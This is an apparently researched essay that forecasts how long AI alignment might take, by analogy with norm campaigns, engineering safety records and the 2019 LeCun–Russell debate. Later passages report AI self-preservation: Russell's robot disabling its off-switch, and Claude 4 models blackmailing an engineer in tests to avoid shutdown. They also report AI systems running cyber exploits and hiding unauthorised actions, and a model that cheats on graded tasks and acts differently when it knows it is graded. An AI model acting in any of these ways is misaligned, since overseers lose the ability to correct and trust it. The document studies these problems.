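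In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their Chinese converts, whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential, because it guaranteed that girls with natural feet would find husbands. From 1895, larger campaigns copied the pledge, and one society eventually had 300,000 members. Campaigners also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet, and explained what binding did to the body.

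A made-up village shows how pledges and persuasion work together. Let *x* be the share of families that leave their daughters' feet natural. Suppose a family values natural feet at 10*x* − 4, since a girl with natural feet has more possible husbands as more families accept them, and values binding at 2*x*, since bound feet confer a little more distinction as they become rarer. If everyone binds, binding is worth 0 and natural feet are worth −4, so no family wants to change alone.

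If 40 per cent of families change together, natural feet are worth 0 to them, so they are no worse off than before. But binding is now worth 0.8, so other families have no reason to join, and those who changed have a reason to go back to binding. A public pledge prevents this because a family that breaks it loses its honour. The tipping point is 50 per cent. Natural feet become the better choice for everyone only when the share of families who change, *x*, passes that level.

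Now suppose the campaign persuades people that binding is worse than they thought, lowering the value they place on it by 2. The tipping point falls to 25 per cent. Since 40 per cent of families have already pledged, well above that level, the rest switch without further pressure. The village may have seemed stuck for years while pledges accumulated, but then it changes almost at once.

Figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, fit this pattern. Mackie reports that 99 per cent of females there had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919. (The figures must refer to successive groups of girls, since women whose feet were bound in the 1890s were still alive in 1919.) Extending the trend of the 1890s, as Pritchett and de Weijer extended theirs for rule of law, would have suggested that the custom would last almost another 190 years, but it lasted only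 20.

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubted that the anti-foot-binding societies ended the custom. Gates surveyed women about foot-binding, and almost none remembered hearing any propaganda against it. Girls with bound feet could still spin and weave at home, and Gates argued that families gave up binding when cheap factory cloth made that work worthless. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, and that other family customs changed much more gradually. For example, parents still chose the spouse in about a fifth of urban marriages in the early 1950s. But if Gates is right, the time from the first society to the end of the custom depended on how fast Chinese industry grew, and is weak evidence of how long it takes to persuade people.

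Mackie also predicted that pledge associations would help to end female genital mutilation in Africa, where families likewise regard the practice as a condition of marriage. Fifteen years later, reviews of the campaigns against it still found slow progress. Many of those campaigns did not use pledges, so they don't properly test his prediction, but their slow progress is a reason not to treat China's speed as normal for such customs.

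### The life cycle of a norm

Political scientists who study international norms describe a similar pattern called the norm life cycle. In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people try to persuade others that some accepted practice is wrong. If they win over enough supporters, the norm passes a tipping point and enters a cascade, in which others adopt it largely to belong or to look respectable. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as most people have with women's right to vote.

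Women's suffrage shows that the stages of norm change can differ widely in length. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. A forecaster in 1890 would have seen four decades of campaigning, but no country had yet given women the vote. Twenty countries had done so by 1930, and about 48 more followed in the next 20 years, some with little pressure from campaigners at home.

The tipping point in this case came when about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm. The campaign against landmines also accelerated at around a third, with 60 governments in favour by May 1997 and more than 120 signing a treaty that December. But researchers identified these thresholds afterwards, and they have no theory that predicts when a norm will tip. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The life cycle describes what successful norms have in common, and a campaigner in the emergence stage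 cannot use it to predict whether success is two years away or eighty.

### An experiment on tipping points

Historical cases cannot show what would have happened if a movement had been slightly smaller, but Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired the members of each group and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how large the group was. Every group still soon settled on a single name.

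The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always used a different name. In five groups, these people made up less than 25 per cent of the total, and all five groups kept the old name. On average, only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In each of the other five groups, the minority made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most or all of the ordinary players switched. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

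The result is good evidence that tipping points exist and can be sharp, but the figure of 25 per cent generalises less well. Earlier estimates were 10 per cent from computer models and 30 to 40 per cent from studies of women in corporate leadership. Centola and colleagues warn that the threshold will vary between settings, depending, for instance, on how many past encounters people take into account when they choose. Nobody in the experiment had grown up with the old name or had a religious reason to keep it. In the researchers' model, a bias towards the established convention raises the threshold only slightly, but they did not test this on people.

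A more basic limit on using the experiment to estimate durations is that the researchers supplied the committed minority. Outside the laboratory, reformers have to assemble that minority themselves, and they have usually spent most of their time doing so. The experiment shows only how quickly a convention can collapse once a quarter of the group rejects it.

### British slavery and American smoking

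Two other well-documented changes, one in law and one in personal habit, are useful comparisons with foot-binding.

English ships began carrying enslaved Africans across the Atlantic in 1562. Individual Quakers condemned slavery from the seventeenth century, but the national campaign began in May 1787, when twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London. They decided to seek an end to the slave trade first and to slavery itself later. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. The House of Lords delayed the measure, and war with France and the slave revolution in Haiti then made reform look dangerous. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

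Slavery in the colonies remained legal for another 26 years. Campaigners regrouped in 1823, and a large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 convinced many people in Britain that slavery could not last. The act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, but it came into force a year later and required most of them to keep working for their former owners without wages as "apprentices". That system ended in 1838. The owners received £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. The act also left out India, where the government withdrew legal recognition from slavery in 1843. In the interior of Sierra Leone, a British protectorate, slavery was legal until 1928.

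Historians have disagreed about the cause here too. Eric Williams argued in the 1940s that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in economic decline. Later historians replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. As with foot-binding, historians are much surer of when the reform happened than of how much of the time before it the campaign needed.

British and American studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in January 1964 the surgeon general, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, endorsed that conclusion in a report. Congress required warning labels in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Minnesota restricted smoking in most indoor public places in 1975, but no state banned it in nearly all workplaces until the 1990s, and many states still have no such ban.

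About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965. The share took until around 2005 to halve, and it was about 11 per cent in the early 2020s. It fell steadily, by roughly half a percentage point a year, with no sign of a cascade. Smoking is not purely a convention, because a smoker can stop without waiting for anyone else, but addiction makes stopping hard. Much of the decline came from young people who never started, and that kind of change takes as long as one generation takes to replace another.

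Rules about where people may smoke took hold much faster. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in March 2004, and inspectors found more than nine in ten premises complying within the first year. Visible conduct, such as smoking in a crowded pub, probably changes sooner than private conduct, such as smoking at home, because other people can enforce the norm themselves.

### Where the clock starts and stops

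Each of these cases has three periods: the time before organised effort began, the time from the start of that effort to a formal change such as a statute, and the time from the formal change until people behaved differently.

| Case | Before organised effort | From organised effort to formal change | From formal change to actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-binding in China | About 900 years, to 1874 | 38 years, to the national ban of 1912 | 7 years in Tinghsien, several decades in some other regions |
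| Slavery in the British Empire | 225 years, from 1562 to 1787 | 20 years for the slave trade, 46 for slavery | 5 years in the Caribbean, 95 in Sierra Leone |
| Smoking in the United States | 14 years from the 1950 studies, about 350 from Virginia's first commercial tobacco crop | 1 year to the warning-label law, 11 to Minnesota's indoor restrictions | 40 years to halve the smoking rate, which is still falling |

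What matters for alignment is how long an organised effort needs to achieve its aim. The end of foot-binding can be said to have taken a thousand years or seven, depending on the starting point, but neither figure measures the length of the effort to end it. The thousand years include nine centuries in which hardly anyone tried to stop the practice. The seven years, from the ban to 1919, leave out the 38 years of campaigning before the ban, and in some places mothers went on binding their daughters' feet long after 1919.

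The choice of starting date can also be arbitrary within a single case. Counting from the start of the national campaign against foot-binding in 1895 would shorten the wait for a ban from 38 years to 17, while counting from the failed edict of 1665 would lengthen it to 247. The British campaign would look much slower if counted from the first Quaker protests in the 1680s. Forecasters face the same choice with alignment research, whose possible starting dates range from 1960 to 2016.

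The end date matters just as much, and the date of formal change is often the wrong one to use. With smoking, formal change came before most of the change in behaviour. In Chinese cities, however, many families had stopped binding feet before the 1912 ban, so the ban partly recorded a change that had already happened. Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833, but most of the people it covered had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. For AI, a published specification or a safety law is a formal change, but the end date should depend on how the systems behave afterwards. A forecaster who uses these cases should therefore add the last two columns of the table. In the fastest places listed, the total is 45 years for foot-binding (Tinghsien) and 51 for slavery (the Caribbean). Halving the American smoking rate took about 41 years from the 1964 report.

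All three are successes that historians remember, so the typical campaign probably takes longer or fails. But none of them had an urgent deadline, and Williamson's crises show that formal rules can change within a few years when people feel threatened. If alignment depends on new norms or institutions, a fair first guess is that it will take roughly four or five decades from the start of organised effort, though it could take much less or much more. Counting from 2016, that would be around 2060, well after most forecasters now expect AI to surpass human researchers.

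Slow progress in the early years is weak evidence of how long the whole effort will take. Alignment research, counted from 2016, is ten years old. When the British campaign against the slave trade was ten years old, in 1797, Parliament had repeatedly rejected its proposals, and the campaign's London committee hardly met for the next seven years. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, three years after the committee resumed its work.

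## Comparisons with engineering programmes and scientific problems

Some writers think alignment research has more in common with making boilers safe or sending people to the Moon than with the campaigns against foot-binding and slavery, which had to change what millions of people wanted or expected of one another. Researchers can test a model, retrain it and test it again without winning a vote or waiting for a generation to grow up. Technical projects also tend to have clearer endpoints. It is easier to agree on whether a spacecraft has landed on the Moon than on whether a country has the rule of law.

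Technical projects vary widely in size. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of the people working on AI safety, prompted a discussion of what to compare the field with. One commenter gave as extremes the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, with one (Isaac Newton). The commenter also suggested cases in between, such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers and ran from 1990 to 2003.

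### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the best-known scale for such comparisons in 2023. Its five marks are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Olah's graph shows how people with different views spread their expectations along the scale.

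Labels such as "as hard as the steam engine" have at least two meanings. Readers of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* pointed out that this one could mean that alignment needs the same total effort or that it poses the same kind of safety problem, and only the first meaning gives forecasters a quantity to measure.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* defines its levels by the techniques that would be enough to align powerful AI, instead of using historical labels. At level 2, developers can train the AI on people's ratings of its behaviour. At level 6 they also need tools that detect deception inside the system, at level 9 they must abandon today's kind of AI, and at level 10 nothing works. The levels only rank difficulty, so level 8 is not twice as hard as level 4, and the gaps between some neighbouring levels may be much larger than others. "Enough" could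 mean that a technique keeps working as AI becomes more capable, or only that it works on a system able to reduce the remaining danger.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, rates dealing with easily detected misbehaviour as at most as hard as developing the steam engine, but he does not rule out that the rest of alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. At the start of 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe from training AI on long-term tasks, such as running a company, that reward it for gathering resources and power. Developers had done little training of that kind by late 2025, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about what it would produce.

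### Counting the work in person-years

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (March 2026), Roger Dearnaley tried to put numbers on Olah's scale, mostly by asking language models for rough estimates.

| Problem | Period counted | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, unsolved | since 1971 | 3,000 to 6,000 so far |
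| Alignment, unsolved | since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 so far |

Dearnaley then asked what steam engineers and rocket engineers had achieved by the time they had done as much work as alignment researchers have. If alignment researchers have done 3,600 person-years of work, steam engineers had done as much on safety by about 1870. By then, engineers had improved the safety valve and physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, but 75 to 88 per cent of the work remained. The equivalent date is in the 1880s for 10,000 person-years, and 1895 or later for 27,000, when the work was almost or entirely done. Few alignment researchers would call their field nearly finished, so Dearnaley concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam safety.

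For rocketry the matching dates are 1945, 1950 and 1954. By 1954 American engineers had a missile that could fly 200 miles, but NASA did not yet exist. Dearnaley thinks alignment is further along than that, partly because investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control human-level AI. He therefore places alignment below Apollo. This investment is poor evidence, though, since investors may expect to profit from AI that nobody has properly aligned.

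These comparisons give a very wide range. If researchers have spent 10,000 person-years on alignment and the total needed is between 15,000 and 3.7 million, the work is between 0.3 and 67 per cent done. Dearnaley's narrower estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, which he calls a gut feeling, comes from a separate survey of recent progress in the field.

### How far the steam comparison moves

The steam estimate consists of 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, 2,000 to 8,000 for safety engineering and codes, 500 to 1,200 for thermodynamics, and 100 to 300 for early inventors. Dearnaley's table lists the inspectors as 500 to 1,500 people over 45 years, which would come to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The published figure could still be right if the inspectorates reached that size only towards the end of that period.

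It is also debatable whether inspectors belong in the count, since they mostly apply what others have discovered, which is closer to upkeep than to research. The next table shows alignment effort to date as a percentage of the whole steam effort, under three ways of counting.

| Treatment of inspectors | Steam total, person-years | Alignment at 3,600 | Alignment at 10,000 | Alignment at 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
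| As published | 15,000 to 30,000 | 12–24% | 33–67% | 90–180% |
| 500 to 1,500 in every year | 25,100 to 77,000 | 5–14% | 13–40% | 35–108% |
| Left out | 2,600 to 9,500 | 38–138% | 105–385% | 284–1,038% |

Alignment researchers have therefore done between a twentieth and ten times as much work as steam safety took. Without the inspectors, steam safety probably took less effort than researchers have already spent on alignment without finishing, which supports Dearnaley's view that alignment is the harder problem. Counting more inspectors weakens that view, because alignment may be unfinished simply because the field is young.

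The alignment range is just as uncertain. Dearnaley took the lowest and highest of several estimates from Claude and ChatGPT, which disagreed so much that he wondered whether one of them was deliberately answering badly. McAleese's count of about 600 full-time technical staff in 2025, growing by 21 per cent a year, provides a partial check. If growth had always been that fast, the total by the end of 2025 would be about 3,500 person-years. Dearnaley's central figure of 10,000 is nearly three times as large because he also counts part-time and less visible researchers. One reader argued from past revisions to McAleese's count that it probably misses between a third and a half of the people.

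The rocketry total uses yet another counting rule. About 97 per cent of it is the American space programme, including everyone who built and launched the machines, whereas the steam figure covers only safety. An equivalent total for AI would include the people who design chips and train models.

A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* added that a person-year now achieves more than in the nineteenth century, thanks to better tools and faster communication. Dearnaley replied that his gut estimate of 10 per cent rests mainly on progress in the last five years, which already includes those advantages. The objection still applies to the comparison with steam. If one modern person-year is worth three Victorian ones, the central alignment figure rises to 30,000 Victorian person-years, the top of the published steam range.

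### What "per cent done" assumes

Calculating a percentage requires a known total, which depends on the endpoint. Dearnaley stops the steam count in 1900, when he considers engines reasonably safe, but American boilers were still exploding often. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from 1881, reports 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. More than 2,000 boilers exploded during the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. With roughly 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, about one in 500 was exploding each year.

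In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state issued boiler rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915, as its *140 Years and Counting* recounts. Moving the endpoint to 1915 would add 7,500 to 22,500 person-years of inspection, assuming 500 to 1,500 inspectors a year. Work on the code continued after 1915. It grew from 114 small pages to more than 16,000 large ones by 2001, and ASME had over 800 volunteers working on it at any one time.

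The percentage complete also depends on whether a forecaster counts years or effort. When the American government founded NASA in 1958, 80 per cent of the years between 1903 and 1972 had passed, but only about 3 per cent of the person-years of work on rocketry had been done. A forecaster who used the 3 per cent figure to predict the date of the first Moon landing would have been badly wrong, because it was only eleven years away.

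Dearnaley projects forward from the guess that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done. If total effort grows by 20 per cent a year, it will reach about two and a half times today's level in five years, which would leave alignment 25 to 50 per cent done. If the number of researchers grew by 50 per cent a year instead, that could rise to between 40 and 80 per cent. At the slower rate, the work would finish between early 2035 and late 2038. The uncertain person-year totals cancel out of this calculation, but it assumes that every unit of effort removes an equal share of the problem. Dearnaley instead expects a long final stretch of painstaking work to make failures rare enough.

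In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky warns that people may find it hard to tell whether their work has reduced the risk from AI at all. Steam engineers could count boiler explosions, but alignment researchers have no comparable count for systems that do not yet exist. They could therefore see much the same evidence whether they were 10 or 60 per cent done.

### More people or a new idea

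Dearnaley guesses that P versus NP will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, and admits that the range is arbitrary. It overlaps with the range for steam safety and is a small fraction of the total for Apollo, yet P versus NP comes after both on Olah's scale. Past Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on an idea that nobody has had, rather than the amount of work.

The Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, because the government had the money to hire hundreds of thousands of people and could give them separate parts of the job. Spending on that scale would do much less to solve the P versus NP problem. Few people are qualified to work on it, and additional researchers might only repeat approaches that mathematicians have shown cannot succeed.

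Those who think alignment depends on an idea no one has had yet doubt that most of the work so far will apply to superintelligent systems. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, for example, dismisses most technical safety work as making no progress on the hard part. If only one person-year in twenty counts, the total falls from 10,000 to 500, and the steam comparison is no use for forecasting.

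In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks human scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could fail and try again. He worries that simple, reliable solutions take a long time to find. For example, most neural networks for decades passed signals between their artificial neurons through a delicate S-shaped function. Researchers eventually replaced it with a function that works much better, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

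That history is a little less discouraging than it looks, because much of the delay was in recognising a good idea that already existed. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had used the simpler function in 1969, and it became popular around 2011, after faster computers and larger datasets had made deep networks worth training. More researchers with better equipment can shorten that kind of delay, unless testing an idea requires a machine that is too dangerous to build.

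On the other side, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that deep learning advanced more through trial, intuition and crude fixes than through theory, and expects alignment to do the same. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, likewise expects no "magic" insight. He compares the field with computer security, where defenders combine many imperfect protections and must install them before they are needed. Dearnaley agrees, and thinks the hope for one special discovery sounds like wishful thinking.

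Both sides could be right about different endpoints. Methods that work for one generation of models have so far come from trial and adjustment, and there is no obvious reason for that to stop while people can still see the errors. A settled theory is much more likely to need a new idea. People disagree about whether trial and adjustment can produce methods that keep working as models become more capable, because it depends on someone noticing what went wrong.

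### Do new fields need a generation?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that demanding fields need at least 30 to 40 years to become what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers share a framework and build steadily on one another's results. In his account, the founders of a new field often have such compelling ideas that their recruits spend years filling in details. It then takes at least 20 to 30 years for a younger generation to develop serious criticisms or find common ground between rival founders. Miller could not think of any group that had sped up this process.

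He took alignment to be 10 to 15 years old and concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35 years, but subtracting 10 to 15 years from 30 to 40 gives 15 to 30. If the field takes 30 to 40 years to mature, it will do so between 2031 and 2041 counting from 2001, or between 2046 and 2056 counting from 2016.

Miller did not list any fields to support his figures, but there is some evidence for his mechanism. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied what happened in the life sciences when an eminent researcher died early. Afterwards, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become influential. This suggests that leading scientists deter newcomers, but the study does not show that a field needs 30 years to recover from its founders.

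Well-known scientific problems took very different lengths of time to solve. Biologists went from the structure of DNA in 1953 to the complete genetic code in 1966. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and physicists had formulated the first two laws of thermodynamics by the early 1850s. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists accepted it only in the late 1960s. These are famous successes chosen with hindsight, so averaging them would be pointless, but 30 years is not a minimum, since the genetic code took only 13.

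The geologists' long wait also suggests that new evidence can speed up a field. Surveys of the ocean floor in the 1950s and 1960s produced evidence that earlier geologists could not have collected, and opinion changed within a few years. Something similar may have happened in alignment. Dearnaley describes a field that, until a few years ago, consisted largely of people trying to clear up basic confusions and privately doubting one another's projects. Since about 2023 researchers have had capable language models to experiment on, and he thinks the field may now be settling into shared methods. If so, its progress depended more on having something to study than on its founders retiring.

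Maturity may be the wrong endpoint, because usable methods can arrive decades before or after a settled theory. Claude Shannon worked out the limits of reliable communication in 1948, and engineers needed another 45 years to find practical codes that came close to them. Physicists, by contrast, were making accurate predictions with quantum mechanics within a few years of formulating it in the 1920s, but they still disagree about what it means a century later.

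### Safety records: steamboats, aircraft and reactors

Dearnaley expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or aviation safety. Records of accidents show how fast engineers in such fields have made failures rarer. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated deaths from boiler explosions on the rivers of the American West for each year from 1825 to 1860. Adding up their yearly figures gives this picture (a person-mile is one person travelling one mile):

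| Period | Deaths | Person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 88 | 0.4 billion | 0.20 |
| 1845–1849 | 547 | 6.6 billion | 0.08 |
| 1856–1860 | 402 | 13.7 billion | 0.03 |

Travel became almost seven times safer in about thirty years, but more than four times as many people died because traffic grew faster than safety improved. AI failures could also increase if each system became more reliable but companies used thirty times as many systems.

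The figures are also relevant to the dispute about new ideas. Dearnaley thinks engineers could not have done a good job of steam safety without most of thermodynamics. But the death rate had more than halved by the late 1840s, before physicists had settled the second law. Langlois and colleagues credit much of the improvement to mechanics who made shafts more precise and boilers easier to clean. A federal law of 1838 had little effect, but a stricter one in 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first.

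Useful research can spread slowly. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that boilers burst because the water inside them turned into explosive hydrogen. Few people on the rivers heard about the results until the government circulated long extracts in 1849. In a more recent example from computer security, Barak notes that experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020. Some people also resist safety measures they know about. Opposition to boiler inspections was fiercest in American country districts, where an article preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes counts 1,985 explosions from 1886 to 1896, compared with only 157 in cities and towns, which had far more steam power.

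Aviation is a more encouraging case, because it combined strong incentives with good data. Barak puts the current rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold in 50 years, equivalent to halving every seven and a half years. At the same pace, AI failures would become only two and a half times rarer in a decade. Barak thinks AI is harder because its abilities are changing much faster than aircraft did, and because it has no single outcome to track comparable to whether a plane landed safely.

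Boilers and aircraft became safer partly because people investigated accidents. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and is said to have driven it into a wall. Someone could add brakes to the next vehicle, but a comparable oversight with a superintelligent AI might leave nobody able to correct it, so even a problem only as hard as building the steam engine could be fatal. One reader objected that developers will train many weaker systems first and can learn from those, although this helps only with mistakes that show up in weaker systems.

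Nuclear engineers have had fewer failures to learn from, since a single meltdown is a disaster. They estimate the risk by listing the ways a reactor could fail and combining the probabilities of each step. In 1975 a large American study put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, when American power reactors had been running for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total. If the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was below 5 per cent. The study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident. By the time of the accident, nuclear engineers had well-tested physics and more than twenty years of experience with commercial reactors, whereas alignment researchers do not yet have a dependable list of the ways a superintelligent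 system could fail, let alone probabilities for them.

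## Whether lessons from governing people transfer to machines

A forecast based on the history of law or social norms assumes that aligning a machine is about as hard as governing people. In a public debate in 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought machines would be far easier to control than people, while the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio gave reasons to think they might be harder.

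### The 2019 exchange

The argument began when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article dismissing fears of an AI takeover. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook thread where it continued. Russell objected with a small mathematical model. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee, a person may switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the person. If the reward is 1 and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot therefore does better by pressing the button, however small *p* is, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

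LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective. If they subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button, the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *c*. A modest penalty therefore solves the problem for that button, but it does nothing to stop the robot from locking the person out of the room. Another participant, Richard Mallah, pointed out that there are too many such exceptions to write them all into an objective. Lawmakers have the same trouble with loopholes, and LeCun took their experience as grounds for optimism.

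His argument has four premises:

- People have corrected bad values for millennia. Parents teach children, laws give adults reasons to behave, and societies even restrain corporations and governments, which are more powerful than any individual.
- Engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas education and law influence people only from outside.
- When an objective turns out to be wrong, someone will notice and correct it before the harm is irreparable.
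- People, or machines working for them, will be strong enough to impose the correction.

LeCun concluded that controlling autonomous machines would be "much, much easier" than controlling people. We can infer little from this about how long it would take, because societies have worked on governing people for millennia without finishing, and a much easier task could still take decades.

Russell replied that people keep giving powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. LeCun saw this as an ordinary correction, while Russell saw it as proof that a company with excellent engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform used by billions of people. Later events support Russell. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that prompted comments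 and shares between friends, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal memos warning that this had made discussion on the platform angrier. Facebook's engineers could have changed the ranking code quickly at any time, but most of the delay came from finding out that the objective was wrong and agreeing to replace it. Direct access to the code does not shorten either step.

Russell's other example was the fossil-fuel industry, which he described as a set of profit-maximising machines. By his account, the companies foresaw global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. LeCun had already conceded that attempts to correct corporations and governments occasionally fail, and considered such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

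Bengio agreed with LeCun that engineers have much more control over machines than lawmakers have over people, but he worried about the trend toward more capable agents. Mistakes in governing weak individuals did limited, local harm. More capable agents can exploit a badly written objective more easily and do more damage with it, which leaves less time to react.

Near the end, LeCun suggested they might all accept that nobody can predict every effect of a set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable and people must change them when harm appears. He thought they might also agree that there should be an easy way to train a machine's finer values through interaction. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could change.

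LeCun also thought the debate premature because essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. That is no longer true. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. We can now compare LeCun's premises with how autonomous systems behave.

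### Changing a machine's values directly

LeCun spoke of modifying a machine's firmware, but a language model's values aren't written in any line of code. Developers change its behaviour by training it on examples or scores, which adjusts billions of numbers inside it. Developers still have freedoms that no government has. They don't need the model's consent, and they can train many copies in different ways, test them all and discard the failures. But they have to experiment to find out how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

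*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort in detail. When placed in fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own, using tools such as email.

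They first tried training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of that material reduced it to about 1 per cent. A developer who relied on this test would have thought the problem almost solved, but separate audits for other kinds of misbehaviour found no improvement.

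Another remedy carried over much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This matched the 1 per cent result using one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

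OpenAI has had similar success. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a little training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness improved a model's results on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception.

The effects of bad training can also spread beyond the training tasks, and researchers cannot reliably predict how far. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began recommending theft and praising Hitler. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. That model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers made it clear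 that the request would be graded. The effect of training also depends on what came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents.

Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, is compatible with this. The researchers found methods that generalized after trying others that did not. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and do not know whether the same methods will keep working on more capable ones.

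Human upbringing has a similar weakness. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another. But society has had a very long time to learn which situations tempt people and to put locks and auditors there, while developers are only beginning to learn where language models go wrong.

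The evidence supports LeCun on speed. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these tests, followed that November. That gap is a quarter of the time Congress took to correct its 2017 tax mistake. Some repairs may soon be faster. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German trade article, describes an automated system at Anthropic that devised its own training methods and reduced all ten of the faults it worked on, each measured on its own benchmark. But after quickly repairing a known fault, the developer still has to find out whether the model behaves better elsewhere.

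### Whether there will be a second try

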